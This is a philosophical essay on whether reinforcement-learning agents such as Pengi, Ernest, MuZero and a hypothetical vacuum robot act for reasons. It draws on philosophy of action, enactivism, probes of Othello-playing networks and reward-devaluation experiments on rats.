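With weights of 9 and 1, the defender goes the wrong way one time in ten by chance. It may seem odd to call such a move the defender's own. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrated the general difficulty by imagining the moment of choice replayed many times. In a thousand replays, the defender would go right about 900 times and left about 100 times, which looks like the behaviour of a weighted coin rather than an agent. Removing chance doesn't obviously help, because the defender's move would then follow from the laws of nature and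 from events before anyone built it.

Räz reports that Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller argued in 2015 that the model counts as an agent because its behaviour comes from its memory, and its memory comes from its own learning history. In *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom* (2012), Briegel had already claimed a primitive kind of freedom for such agents, although physical law governs them completely. Müller and Briegel argue in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (2018) that deliberation of this kind can be an example of free agency in a world that contains real chance.

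Their answer works for the proportion of moves. The defender goes right about 900 times in the replays, rather than 500, because of what happened to it in earlier rounds. The answer works less well for a single move. When the defender goes left at a right arrow, its history explains why this was unlikely, but not why it happened. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025) makes a similar point against others who defend open choices. It asks why anyone would want the power to act differently from how their character, desires and deliberations determine, since using it would separate them from their own choice.

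There is at least a good reason to want a policy that includes some chance. In the game without forgetting, a defender that always made the move with the greater weight would miss every attack after the reversal and never discover its mistake. Chance makes the defender move wrongly now and then, but it also lets the defender learn. However, this justifies the policy as a whole, and the designers chose that policy. Räz avoids the dispute by noting that the model can also run in a deterministic world. If ownership comes from learning, it does not depend on whether the randomness is genuine.

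### What the designer chose

The designers of the invasion game also chose the reward. The reversal is usually described as a change in what the arrows mean, which the defender has to relearn in order to go on blocking. If the designers had instead kept the arrows' meaning and begun to reward the defender for letting the attacker in, the defender would have seen the same arrows and earned the same rewards for the same moves, and its weights would have changed in exactly the same way. Because nothing in the model distinguishes a change in the world from a change in the goal, the designers are the ones who have the aim of blocking attackers, if anyone in this game has it.

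Philosophers have discussed similar worries about people. In a case by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly because over the years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until their dean hires brainwashers, who implant Ann's values in Beth without her knowledge. The two women now value the same things, but Mele holds that Beth's new values are not autonomously hers, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life. An engineer could similarly type the weights 9 and 1 into a new defender, which would then behave just like one that had earned eight rewards.

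Another of Mele's cases suggests that a normal history may not be enough. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana creates a human zygote that she has designed to grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie in the meantime, and he learns as other people do. If the act is still not up to him, learning does not guarantee control. The designers of the invasion game are more like Diana than like the brainwashers, because they set up the starting weights, the rule and the arrows, and knew what the defender would learn.

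One can resist this conclusion, because foresight alone does not seem to stop a disposition from belonging to the one who learned it. Parents also arrange their children's surroundings so that the children will become honest, and often succeed, but we do not say that the honesty belongs to the parents. Harry Frankfurt went further and held that what matters is whether a person now identifies with the desire that moves her, however she came by it.

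Räz cites John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza for the view that ownership is essentially historical. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that this history must include taking responsibility for a mechanism, which is how people make it their own. People do this by seeing that their choices affect the world, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do, and basing this view of themselves on evidence. Children learn to see themselves this way partly from how adults treat them.

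The defender meets none of these conditions, and Räz does not require it to, because he is interested only in thin agency. But without them it is less clear why an agent's history should give it control. A defender with typed-in weights and a working learning rule would adjust to the reversal as fast as one that had learned the same weights, so if control means being able to correct one's behaviour now, the two have it equally.

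The philosopher Chandra Sripada presented the strongest case against letting learning settle whose reasons an agent's dispositions are in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He imagines an agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it does not know where the cheese is, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. Nor can it learn to prefer them, because learning uses the reward function to update the values of its actions and does not change the reward function itself. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not morally responsible for the bad things it does, and that the same is true of every reinforcement learner.

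He considers several ways to escape this constraint. A larger and more complicated world would not remove it, and random choices would only make the agent harder to predict. One could add a higher-order reward that the agent uses to choose among possible reward functions, but someone would have to fix that reward in advance. One could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, which would let it improve its principles by reasoning. But another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and moral arguments would then have no influence on it.

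Another hope is that agents with different rewards might converge on the right aims, just as Bayesian learners who start with different degrees of belief converge as evidence comes in, provided they have not ruled anything out. Sripada replies that degrees of belief correspond to the values a reinforcement learner learns, whereas the reward corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which the Bayesian's beliefs improve, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

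The argument is persuasive about the reward, but it is about responsibility, and an agent can act for a reason without being responsible for caring about it. A child who never chose to like sweets still opens the cupboard because there are sweets in it. Sripada thinks it is plausible that humans are reinforcement learners, though he calls this an open empirical question. If they are, his conclusion applies to them too, and they are not responsible for what they do. But they would still act for reasons, as when they take an umbrella because it is raining.

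He also allows that particular aims can be learned even if their basis is innate. In his example, someone who enjoys displays of athleticism and time with his father becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team. So even if designers choose what an artificial agent's rewards ultimately depend on, the agent may still acquire more specific aims that they did not choose.

### Norms of one's own

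Enactivists, who explain cognition by the way living things sustain themselves through their own activity, have a different objection to rewards. A bacterium dies if it finds no food, so food is good for it whatever an observer thinks. A vacuum doesn't fall apart when it earns no points, and its standard of success comes from its engineers, even though the process that follows this standard runs inside the machine. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to regulate its interactions with its environment by norms that come from its own conditions of survival, so their definition of agency excludes the vacuum.

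Even when a vacuum has to return to its charger before its battery runs flat, a flat battery does not destroy it, and its owner can recharge it a year later. If engineers made the vacuum lose everything it had learned whenever the battery ran out, an enactivist could still say that it did not produce or repair itself.

Some enactivists look for self-maintenance in behaviour instead of metabolism. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) describes a habit as a fragile pattern of activity that lasts only because performing it creates the conditions for performing it again. The paper presents a robot controller built on this idea. The controller tends to repeat what the robot did in similar circumstances, and it strengthens or weakens past movements according to whether they support a larger network of coordinated activities. A simulated or physical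 body with this controller needs no separate score for success. In the experiment, a robot used random movement and repetition to learn a simple task of telling objects apart.

The controller comes closer to setting the standard it follows, but does not fully set it, because the designers gave it the network that its movements had to support. It is also doubtful that habits are a source of reasons. Nail-biting may maintain itself very well, but that does not give a person a reason to bite her nails.

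In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) reject the contrast between organisms and programs. They argue that a bacterium does only what its state and the forces of nature determine, so it follows rules just as a program does. If creatures for which things matter evolved from such organisms, they see no reason in principle why programs could not develop in the same direction. In their view, the requirement is that a system see itself as having goals.

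They therefore built a program that starts with no notion of goals and observes its own behaviour. It learns what its actions require and bring about, which states it could be described as striving for, and how each action contributed to reaching them. This gives it something like a view of itself as bringing things about, which is the first part of what Fischer and Ravizza require. But Botelho and colleagues allow that a system may see itself as having goals that do not determine what it does. Its account of itself would then resemble that of the people who praised an item's quality when they had chosen it for its position.

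Survival does not determine what reasons people have, even if enactivists are right that nothing can matter to a system with nothing to lose. A hunger striker, for example, refuses the food she needs to survive for the sake of a cause. To explain human reasons, enactivists must therefore allow norms to develop beyond the needs of the body that made them possible. They then need a further argument to show that such norms could not also develop in a system that never had such a body.

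### Where the agent begins and ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reject an assumption behind all these disputes, that it is clear what belongs to the system and what lies outside it. They start from four conditions, based largely on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that one can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions only relative to a reference frame, their term for a set of choices the observer makes.

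The clearest case is the agent's boundary. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw a learning program's boundary around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues report Nan Jiang's result that this choice can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

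They treat the other conditions in the same way. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have that temperature as its goal. One observer may count any change of output as adaptation, while another sees a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. Räz and his critics disagree about the switching rule in this way.

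Where we draw the defender's boundary also affects whether its dispositions are its own. If the defender consists of its clips, its weights, the learning rule and the random source, then it changed its own weights in response to its rewards. If it consists only of the current table of probabilities, the learning rule rewrites it from outside, much as the brainwashers rewrote Beth's values. The chance moves are also the defender's own on the wide boundary, but on the narrow one something outside it causes them.

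Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they have not yet precisely defined a frame or formally proved their claim. A judgement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are matters of fact. Some boundaries also suit particular questions better than others. The boundary has to include whatever detects the arrow if we are asking whether the arrow made the defender go right, and it has to include the learning rule if we are asking whether the defender could give up a habit that no longer works.

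## Representing the situation one acts in

In the invasion game, a right arrow counts in favour of moving right until the attacker begins to point the wrong way, and then it counts in favour of moving left. Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons in general work like this. On this view, called holism about reasons, a fact that favours an action in one situation may count against it in another, or have no bearing on it. For example, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who believes he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

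A wet floor is likewise a reason for the vacuum to turn away if its wheels will slip, but a reason to drive on if its owner has fitted a mop and sent it to clean up a spill. If Dancy is right, a list that pairs each trigger with one response cannot capture what there is reason to do, because that depends on the rest of the situation as well as the trigger.

### A richer rule

One can reply that the list was too short, and that the rule could be "turn away from wet floors unless the mop is fitted", with more exceptions added as they come up. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that holism is compatible with such rules. Suppose that pleasure counts in favour of an action unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. Pleasure is then a reason in some situations and not in others, as holism claims, but one short rule covers all of these situations.

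Dancy doubts that the exceptions come to an end. He also distinguishes facts that favour an action from facts that merely enable something else to favour it. If I promised to help you move house, the promise favours helping. It would not if you had forced me to make it, but the absence of force is not a further reason to help. A rule that treats all the circumstances alike can produce the right response without distinguishing the reason from the conditions that enable it.

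The rule need not be a giant look-up table, so its size is less of a problem than it seems. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* describes Blockhead, a fixed circuit of 152 logic gates that acts correctly in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) arrangements of blocks, far more than it could list one by one. Holism therefore doesn't rule out that a machine with a fixed rule can respond to reasons, though it does show that the rule must take in more of the situation than a single trigger.

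No agent can take in everything, however. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, imagines a squirrel that can drink, stuff its cheeks with acorns or preen itself. If it can combine these three actions, do them in different orders or do one to make another possible, it already has 34 ways to organise them. Working out what is relevant without going through all the possibilities is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. Djedovic argues that living agents avoid the problem's original form because they encounter their surroundings as opportunities for action, without first building a neutral description. But they still have too many opportunities to choose from.

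### Triggers and representations

An input can trigger a response even if nothing in the system stands for the situation. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) discuss a well-known example from the 1950s, the "fly detectors" in a frog's visual system, which respond to small dark dots moving against a still background. On Dretske's account, such a cell might misrepresent a bead as a fly, but its activity still depends on a dot being present at the time.

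Suppose instead that the vacuum keeps a map, and at nine o'clock it records that the kitchen floor is wet. At ten it is in the hall, where its sensor detects no damp, and it chooses a route that avoids the kitchen. The floor has dried by then, so the map entry is wrong, but it still guides the vacuum. The vacuum can also combine the entry with other information, such as whether the mop is fitted, and a new reading at the kitchen door would correct it. I will call such a state a situational representation, because it stands for the agent's circumstances in terms that bear on what the agent can do there.

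Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov (2006), in *Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics*, adopt the psychologist Mark Bickhard's objection that a machine cannot detect errors in the symbols its designers build into it. An engineer can compare such a symbol with the world, but the machine has only its symbols. If someone tells the machine that a symbol is wrong, it can at best replace that symbol with others from the same ready-made set. Bickhard's alternative is the "situation image", which indicates the interactions that are possible now and how they might continue. If an interaction goes differently from what the image indicated, the system has evidence of a mistake without needing an observer.

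### Pengi and the bee chasing me

Agre and Chapman (1987) describe Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block into it. At the time, most AI researchers explained organised behaviour by plans that an agent makes and then carries out. Pengi instead selects an action anew at every moment, and Agre and Chapman claim that this produces "apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of the world.

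Pengi uses what Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls deictic representation, which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. A conventional program might instead give each block a name and coordinates. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes, gives examples such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me". If a second bee takes over the chase, it becomes the bee chasing me, and the same rules apply to it.

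This is a simple way to handle some of the variation that holists describe. A block is an obstacle when it stands in the penguin's way and a weapon when there is a bee behind it. Pengi registers the block in a different role each time, so it does not need a list of exceptions to "blocks are obstacles". If the bee behind the block is the reason for kicking it, Pengi has a state that picks out that bee in terms of what the penguin can do about it.

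But some reasons depend on which individual is involved. If you borrowed an umbrella from a neighbour, you have a reason to return it to her, not to whoever is standing at her door. Agre allows that agents may also represent particular individuals, as people do in language, but he thinks that keeping track of identity rarely helps in routine activity, which may be true of Pengi's dealings with bees. Pengi is also limited because it did not learn its categories or rules. If kicked blocks stopped crushing bees, it would keep kicking them.

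### Ernest: a situation made of interactions

In *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition*, Georgeon and Ritter (2011) built an agent called Ernest that starts with much less. On a grid, Ernest can turn left, turn right, touch the square ahead or try to move forward. Each attempt returns only success or failure. They call an action together with its result an interaction, and they gave each interaction a fixed value.

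| Interaction | Value |
|---|---|
| Moving forward | 5 |
| Bumping into a wall | −5 |
| Turning left or right | −1 |
| Touching a wall | −1 |
| Touching an empty square | 0 |

Ernest learns which interactions follow which. It has no symbol for a wall, no map and no final goal. Whenever one interaction follows another, Ernest stores the pair and counts how often it has occurred. Stored pairs can become parts of longer sequences, which Ernest builds up gradually. The value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its parts.

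To choose an action, Ernest finds the stored pairs that begin with something it has just done. Each pair then proposes its second member with a certain strength:

strength = number of times the pair has occurred × value of the proposed interaction

In one run, Ernest had moved forward once and bumped into a wall once in circumstances like its present ones. The proposals for moving forward therefore totaled 1 × 5 + 1 × (−5) = 0. Those for turning totaled −2, and touching had a default score of 0. Ernest chose at random between moving forward and touching, moved forward, and hit a wall.

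Sixteen decisions later, Ernest tried a stored sequence of touching an empty square and then moving forward, but this time it touched a wall. The result did not match the one in the sequence, so Ernest stopped and lost 1 point instead of 5. From then on, it touched before moving. This is a simple case of what Bickhard asks for, because a mismatch inside the agent changed what it did, without correction from an engineer.

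Georgeon and Ritter call Ernest's representation of its situation its scope. The scope contains interactions and sequences that Ernest has just completed, but leaves out most sequences that have not yet occurred often enough. Without this limit, the number of sequences learned at each step would grow like the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. At one point in the same run, the scope covered six steps: touching an empty square, moving forward, touching a wall, turning right, touching another empty square and moving forward. Because earlier steps affect its choice, Ernest can respond differently to touching a wall on different occasions.

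Georgeon and Ritter ran Ernest 100 times in a small loop of corridor, clearing its memory after each run. In 86 runs it learned to circle the whole loop, and in 22 of these it found the best routine, which is to move forward twice and turn, earning 9 points in three steps. In the remaining 14 runs it settled into a routine that did not take it round the loop. The final routines earned an average of 1.92 points per step. The average was −0.93 without learning and −0.38 when Ernest could learn only pairs of single interactions, so most of the improvement came from learning longer sequences.

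In a more complicated environment, Ernest could also touch the squares to its left and right. In the run that Georgeon and Ritter report, it stopped bumping into walls after 67 decisions. Later, when it touched a wall ahead, it would touch the square to its left. If that was blocked too, it would touch the square to its right, and turn right if that square was free. Touching and turning differed for Ernest only in their values and in what followed them, since nobody had labelled one as perception and the other as action.

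These results show that an agent can build a useful record of its situation from very little. Georgeon and Ritter go further and say that Ernest understands its scope "in a pragmatic sense", because it can use the scope to follow its motivations. But the same mechanism makes Ernest spin on the spot forever if turning has a positive value, and Ernest easily gets stuck in a routine that is not the best one. Its grasp of space is also poor. Gay, Mille and colleagues (2016) report in *Autonomous construction and exploitation of a spatial memory by a self-motivated agent* that agents of this kind could not detect that three left turns are equivalent to one right turn, and that they stopped pursuing an object when it left the range of their sensors, even if it was just behind them.

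Gay and colleagues therefore added a memory that records where things are relative to the agent and which interactions they make possible. In simulations, agents with this memory learned to take several surrounding objects into account, approaching some and avoiding others. Like the vacuum's map, such a memory can be wrong about something the agent cannot currently sense. The scope mostly concerns what the agent has just done and can do next, so it can support "I can move forward here" as a consideration but not "there is food behind me".

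### Learned world models and the swirling leaf

A learned world model predicts what would follow from an action. In MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, a network turns the current position into a pattern of numbers called a hidden state. Given this state and a possible move, it computes the next hidden state and predicts the reward, the value and the most promising moves. Training corrects only these predictions, so hidden states are, as MuZero's designers Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues write, "free to represent the environment in whatever way is relevant" to reward (quoted in Rusanen and colleagues). Pengi's designers know what "the bee chasing me" means because they chose it, but MuZero's designers would have to investigate to find out what its hidden states stand for.

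Some philosophers think that skilled action needs no representations. The enactivists Erik Myin and Daniel Hutto give the example of chasing and grasping a swirling leaf. On their view, the movements are directed at the leaf without representing it.

Rusanen and colleagues reply that this might be true of a fly, which has little inertia, short delays and few options. A person reaching for a leaf has to combine sight, touch and the sense of where the arm is, and to control eyes, limbs and posture together. Coping with a changing environment also requires trying new actions. Reinforcement learning explains how a system could do this with estimates of expected reward and forward models, which predict the results of actions. Rusanen and colleagues regard both as representations. They think enactivists overlook them by assuming that a representation must be like a percept, whose job is to show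 how things are. Value estimates and forward models instead serve to find opportunities for successful action.

An enactivist could answer that we may be wrong to call these states representations, since a number in a controller might affect movement just as the tension of a spring does. The best response is that these states, unlike a spring's tension, can be mistaken, and that the learner uses the mistakes, as the vacuum does when it corrects its estimate of the reward for crossing the corridor. But this shows only that the estimate represents an amount of reward, not that it represents the flour in the kitchen.

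Forward models are more promising in this respect, but not every reinforcement learner has one, and DQN plays well without one. Rusanen and colleagues also hold that a forward model represents the algorithm's own "synthetic environment", not hands and leaves in the real world. Taken strictly, this would mean that an agent that chooses by such a model responds only to states of its own description, not to the leaf. That seems too strong for a robot whose model receives camera images and fails when the leaf is not where it predicted. Rusanen and colleagues also say that success in real tasks often requires the synthetic environment to correspond closely enough to the real one. When it does, and errors in the real world correct the model, it is reasonable to say that the model is about the leaf.

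### Detaching from the present situation

The vacuum that avoids the kitchen from the hall acts on something it cannot currently detect in its surroundings. Djedovic calls this kind of cognition "desituated" and considers it the difference between responding to reasons and merely responding to the world. A bacterium that swims towards sugar responds to the world, and we can explain its behavior by its goal and the sugar around it. To explain why a student is reading a textbook, we also have to mention what she takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the book covers the exam material.

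The two kinds of explanation also differ in how they account for failure. If a creature that responds only to the world fails to reach its goal, it has simply done the wrong thing. The student can fail in two ways. If the exam covers something else, she acted reasonably on a false assumption, as Othello would have if infidelity were a reason to kill. If she believes the book is useless and reads it anyway in order to pass, she has failed to respond to her own view of the situation. Experimenters can look for the same difference in robots by checking whether a robot that fails was sensibly following a faulty map or failing to use an accurate one.

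Agents probably don't have to detach themselves every time they act for a reason. A driver who brakes because a child has run into the road acts for a reason, and everything relevant is in front of her. But she would also brake if a passenger told her that a child was hidden behind a parked van. A more plausible requirement is that an agent be able to respond to the same consideration when the thing it concerns is out of sight. Pengi does not seem able to do this for bees that are off the screen, and Ernest cannot do it for food behind its back. An agent with a spatial memory or a world model can do it to some extent. Georgeon and Ritter wanted to bring Ernest closer to this ability by letting it hold back an action and simulate it internally first.

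Djedovic regards the difference between the bacterium and the student as one of degree, and these cases fit that view. The vacuum's map does not depend on its current damp reading but is still tied to its current task, while a person can consider a situation unrelated to anything she is doing. Taking the world to be a certain way is also not enough to meet the taking condition, because the vacuum could record that the kitchen is wet without taking the wetness to count in favour of anything.

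### What trained networks encode

Researchers can look inside a trained network for a representation of its situation. The best-known experiment concerns Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network of the type used in language models to predict the next move from the moves so far. It received only the names of squares, with no board and no rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01 per cent of the time.

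Li and colleagues then used probes, which are small separate networks trained to extract information from the main network's activity. Their best probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when the main network had random weights. So the trained network contained information about the board, which had never been part of its input. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this information takes a simpler form when discs are classified as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network therefore represents discs somewhat as Pengi represents bees, by their relation to the one who acts.

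A probe may read information that has no effect on what a system does. The vacuum's motors might draw slightly more current on wet tiles, so an engineer could tell from the current whether the floor was wet, even if the control program never used that information. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from scattered information. The CoinRun agent received images that showed the coin, and a probe might well find the coin's position somewhere in its network, but moving the coin hardly affected where the agent ran. If a representation has no influence on an action, what it represents cannot be the agent's reason for that action.

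Testing whether a network uses a representation requires changing the representation and seeing what happens. Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activity so that the probe indicated a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, because the predictions changed to fit the new board, whereas any disturbance might have changed them in some way.

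Later work suggests that such representations are common but often partial. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that Othello networks tend to treat different boards alike if those boards allow the same next moves. When such a network was trained further to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The paper also describes a network that predicted the orbits of planets well but did not apply Newton's law of gravitation when it was adapted to predict the forces on them.

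A network does not have to keep a running record of its situation either. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas studied models that had to work out the order of some objects after a series of swaps. Using probes and interventions, they found that the models combined neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, and then combined those, instead of updating the order one swap at a time. Such a model can give the right final order without representing every intermediate order.

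A partial representation may be enough for the task and still limit the considerations an agent can respond to. If two boards allow the same moves but only one is winning, a network that does not distinguish them cannot respond to the difference. Even a full representation of the situation would not give the Othello network a reason to move. A player who sees that a corner is free has a reason to take it, because discs in corners can never be flipped. A network that has learned only which moves are legal in random games may also represent the corner as free, but it has no goal that the advantage would serve.

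## Habit, planning and the value of outcomes

The Othello network represents its situation but has no goal, while the vacuum in the hall does have a goal but does not represent the flour. To act for the sake of an outcome, an agent seems to need to represent what its action will bring about and to have a separate measure of how good that would be. Psychologists have tested rats for this combination since the early 1980s, and engineers can run the same test on machines.

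### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and pressing brings it. Or it may press out of habit, because past rewards have linked the sight of the lever to pressing, in which case it would press even if it no longer wanted the food. While the rat still wants the food, an observer cannot tell which explanation is right.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats' lever pressing depends on the current value of the food it earns. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then made one group averse to the food it had worked for by making the rats ill after they ate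 it. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

The test depends on the food no longer coming. If it had still come, the rats could have discovered that pressing now led to something nasty, and anything that passes the results test would then have pressed less. With no food coming, a rat could hold back only by combining two things it had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. In both experiments, the rats that had turned against the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. The illness alone cannot explain this, because the controls had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong.

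Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the test for children between two and four, using cartoons instead of food and boredom instead of illness. The children learned to start clips from two cartoons by moving pictures on a touch screen. After watching one cartoon over and over, they mostly chose the action that had started the other.

Long practice can change the result. In 1982 Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500, and then spoiled the food. The rats with 100 rewards pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good, which psychologists call a habit. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* also pressed out of habit. They had learned to avoid sucrose pellets and ate far fewer of them, yet in the test without food they pressed as often as rats with no aversion. They pressed less than the others only once pressing produced pellets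 again, so they passed the results test but failed the devaluation test.

Repetition does not always produce a habit, so the amount of training alone does not show whether an animal is acting from habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions. They still pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar water, although individual rats differed in how this sensitivity changed over time. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats stayed sensitive to the food's value after long training if they had been choosing between two levers with different foods, but not if they had only one lever.

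Adams suggested that a rat at first represents what the food is like, but after long practice represents only how good it is. The rat would then resemble the vacuum when the vacuum relies on its estimate for crossing the corridor.

### Telling the vacuum that flour is worthless

Suppose the vacuum has crossed the corridor so often that its value estimates have settled at 9 for crossing, 10 for cleaning up the flour and 1 for the doormat. Its engineers now decide that cleaning up flour will earn no reward, and they want to give the vacuum this information.

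This is easy if the vacuum is model-based. It then stores what each action leads to and, in a separate list, how much each result is worth. The engineers change one entry in the list from 10 to 0. In the hall, the vacuum works out the value of crossing afresh:

0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

The doormat is worth 1, so the vacuum cleans the doormat on its next run, without having made a single disappointing trip.

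A model-free vacuum has no list to change. The nearest equivalent of what happened to the rats would be to put it in the kitchen and let it clean up flour without reward until its estimate for cleaning fell to about 0. Back in the hall, it would still set off for the kitchen, because its estimate for crossing changes only when it crosses and would still be 9. Each trip would halve that estimate, and it would take four more trips for the estimate to fall below the one for the doormat.

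If the engineers do nothing except stop the points, the vacuum takes longer. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimates change like this:

| Trip | Estimate for crossing afterwards | Estimate for cleaning up flour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The first trip does not lower the estimate for crossing, because the vacuum corrects that estimate on reaching the kitchen, when its estimate for the flour is still 10 points. The estimate for crossing falls below 1 only after six fruitless trips, and on the seventh run the vacuum stays with the doormat. It responds to the consequences of its actions, but only those it has already encountered.

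Model-based control can require a lot of computation. An agent with four possible moves that looks ten steps ahead has 4¹⁰ sequences to consider, more than a million, whereas a stored estimate can simply be looked up. A planner also depends on its model, and if the model leaves out a wall, the planner will choose routes that run into it.

Passing the devaluation test does not prove that an agent has a model, either. If the value of flour had varied daily during training, and a display in the hall had always shown it, a model-free vacuum could have learned one estimate for crossing when the display shows 10 and another for when it shows 0. It would change its behavior as soon as the display changed, but only by looking up a different estimate. The test is more convincing when the agent has never encountered the new value, and examining the agent's internal workings is better still.

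### Butlin's argument from planning

Butlin's 2023 argument, which Dung quotes in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, makes this difference the basis for ascribing reasons to machines. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An agent acts for a reason if it represents a fact that counts in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on the basis of that fact.
2. Model-based learners represent which states follow from which actions, and how valuable those states are.
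3. Facts about what an action leads to count in favour of it, given the learner's goals.
4. Model-based learners use these representations to choose what to do.
5. So model-based learners act for reasons.

The model-based vacuum fits the second and third steps well. When it crosses the corridor, one of its states represents that the corridor leads to the kitchen, and another represents the value of the flour there. If the flour is gone and the model is out of date, the vacuum acts on a false consideration, as Othello did. So "fact" in the first step has to include what the agent represents as a fact.

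The vacuum's case also avoids the problem with Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened only from fright. The vacuum's calculation selects crossing only because crossing scores as serving its goal better than the doormat does. If the model had represented the corridor as leading to an empty room, the same calculation would have kept the vacuum in the hall.

The fourth step excludes some systems that engineers also call model-based. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that planning can mean using a model during training or at the moment of decision. Imagine a vacuum that simulates runs while it charges at night and chooses by its stored estimates during the day. If its engineers set the value of flour to zero in the evening, six simulated trips will bring the estimate for crossing below 1, and in the morning it will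 clean the doormat. It passes the devaluation test if it has a night to update its estimates, but when it chooses, it uses only two stored numbers. It is somewhat like a person who decides at bedtime to take an umbrella and picks it up in the morning without thinking, except that the person could still recall what the umbrella was for.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, a claim about what is sufficient for acting for a reason. The vacuum represents the flour, and the flour favours crossing. This does not show that the vacuum represents the flour as favouring crossing. If it doesn't, anyone who accepts the taking condition will reject the first step.

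### Dung's objection

Dung objects to the same step for a different reason. He argues that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, in which a system represents the outcomes of its actions separately from the value of those outcomes and combines the two. Dung divides agency into five dimensions, and he places this kind of control under goal-directedness, not under the dimension that concerns acting for reasons. As he notes, Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by acting for reasons.

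Dung argues that such calculations also occur in people without giving them reasons. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may predict the results of several movements and select one that keeps her elbow clear of the teapot. She cannot reflect on these predictions or consciously experience them. Yet they represent facts that favour the movement, and they guide it, so Butlin's first step implies that she would keep her elbow at that angle for a reason. Dung thinks this is wrong, because reasons must belong to, or depend on, mental states of the person rather than of a subsystem.

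The example works well against the first step as it stands, but its implications for the vacuum are less clear. In the human case, the person has beliefs of her own, and the motor predictions are not among them. A vacuum whose single planner governs everything it does has no other beliefs from which the planner could be cut off. Either the planner's states are the vacuum's own, or the vacuum has no states of the required kind. Dung would need a further argument for the second option, and his own conditions, which include an ability to reflect on one's reasons, provide one only for those who already think that acting for reasons requires that much.

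A weaker requirement would be that a state can guide many different things the agent does. This would still exclude the elbow, because the motor predictions affect little besides how the arm moves, whereas the woman's knowledge that there is coffee in the cup affects what she says, whether she puts the kettle on and what she buys on the way home. A vacuum whose record of the flour affects its route, the brush it selects and when it recharges would be a better candidate than one that uses the record only for steering. An experimenter could test how widely the record is used by changing it and watching what else changes.

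### Goals that undermine each other

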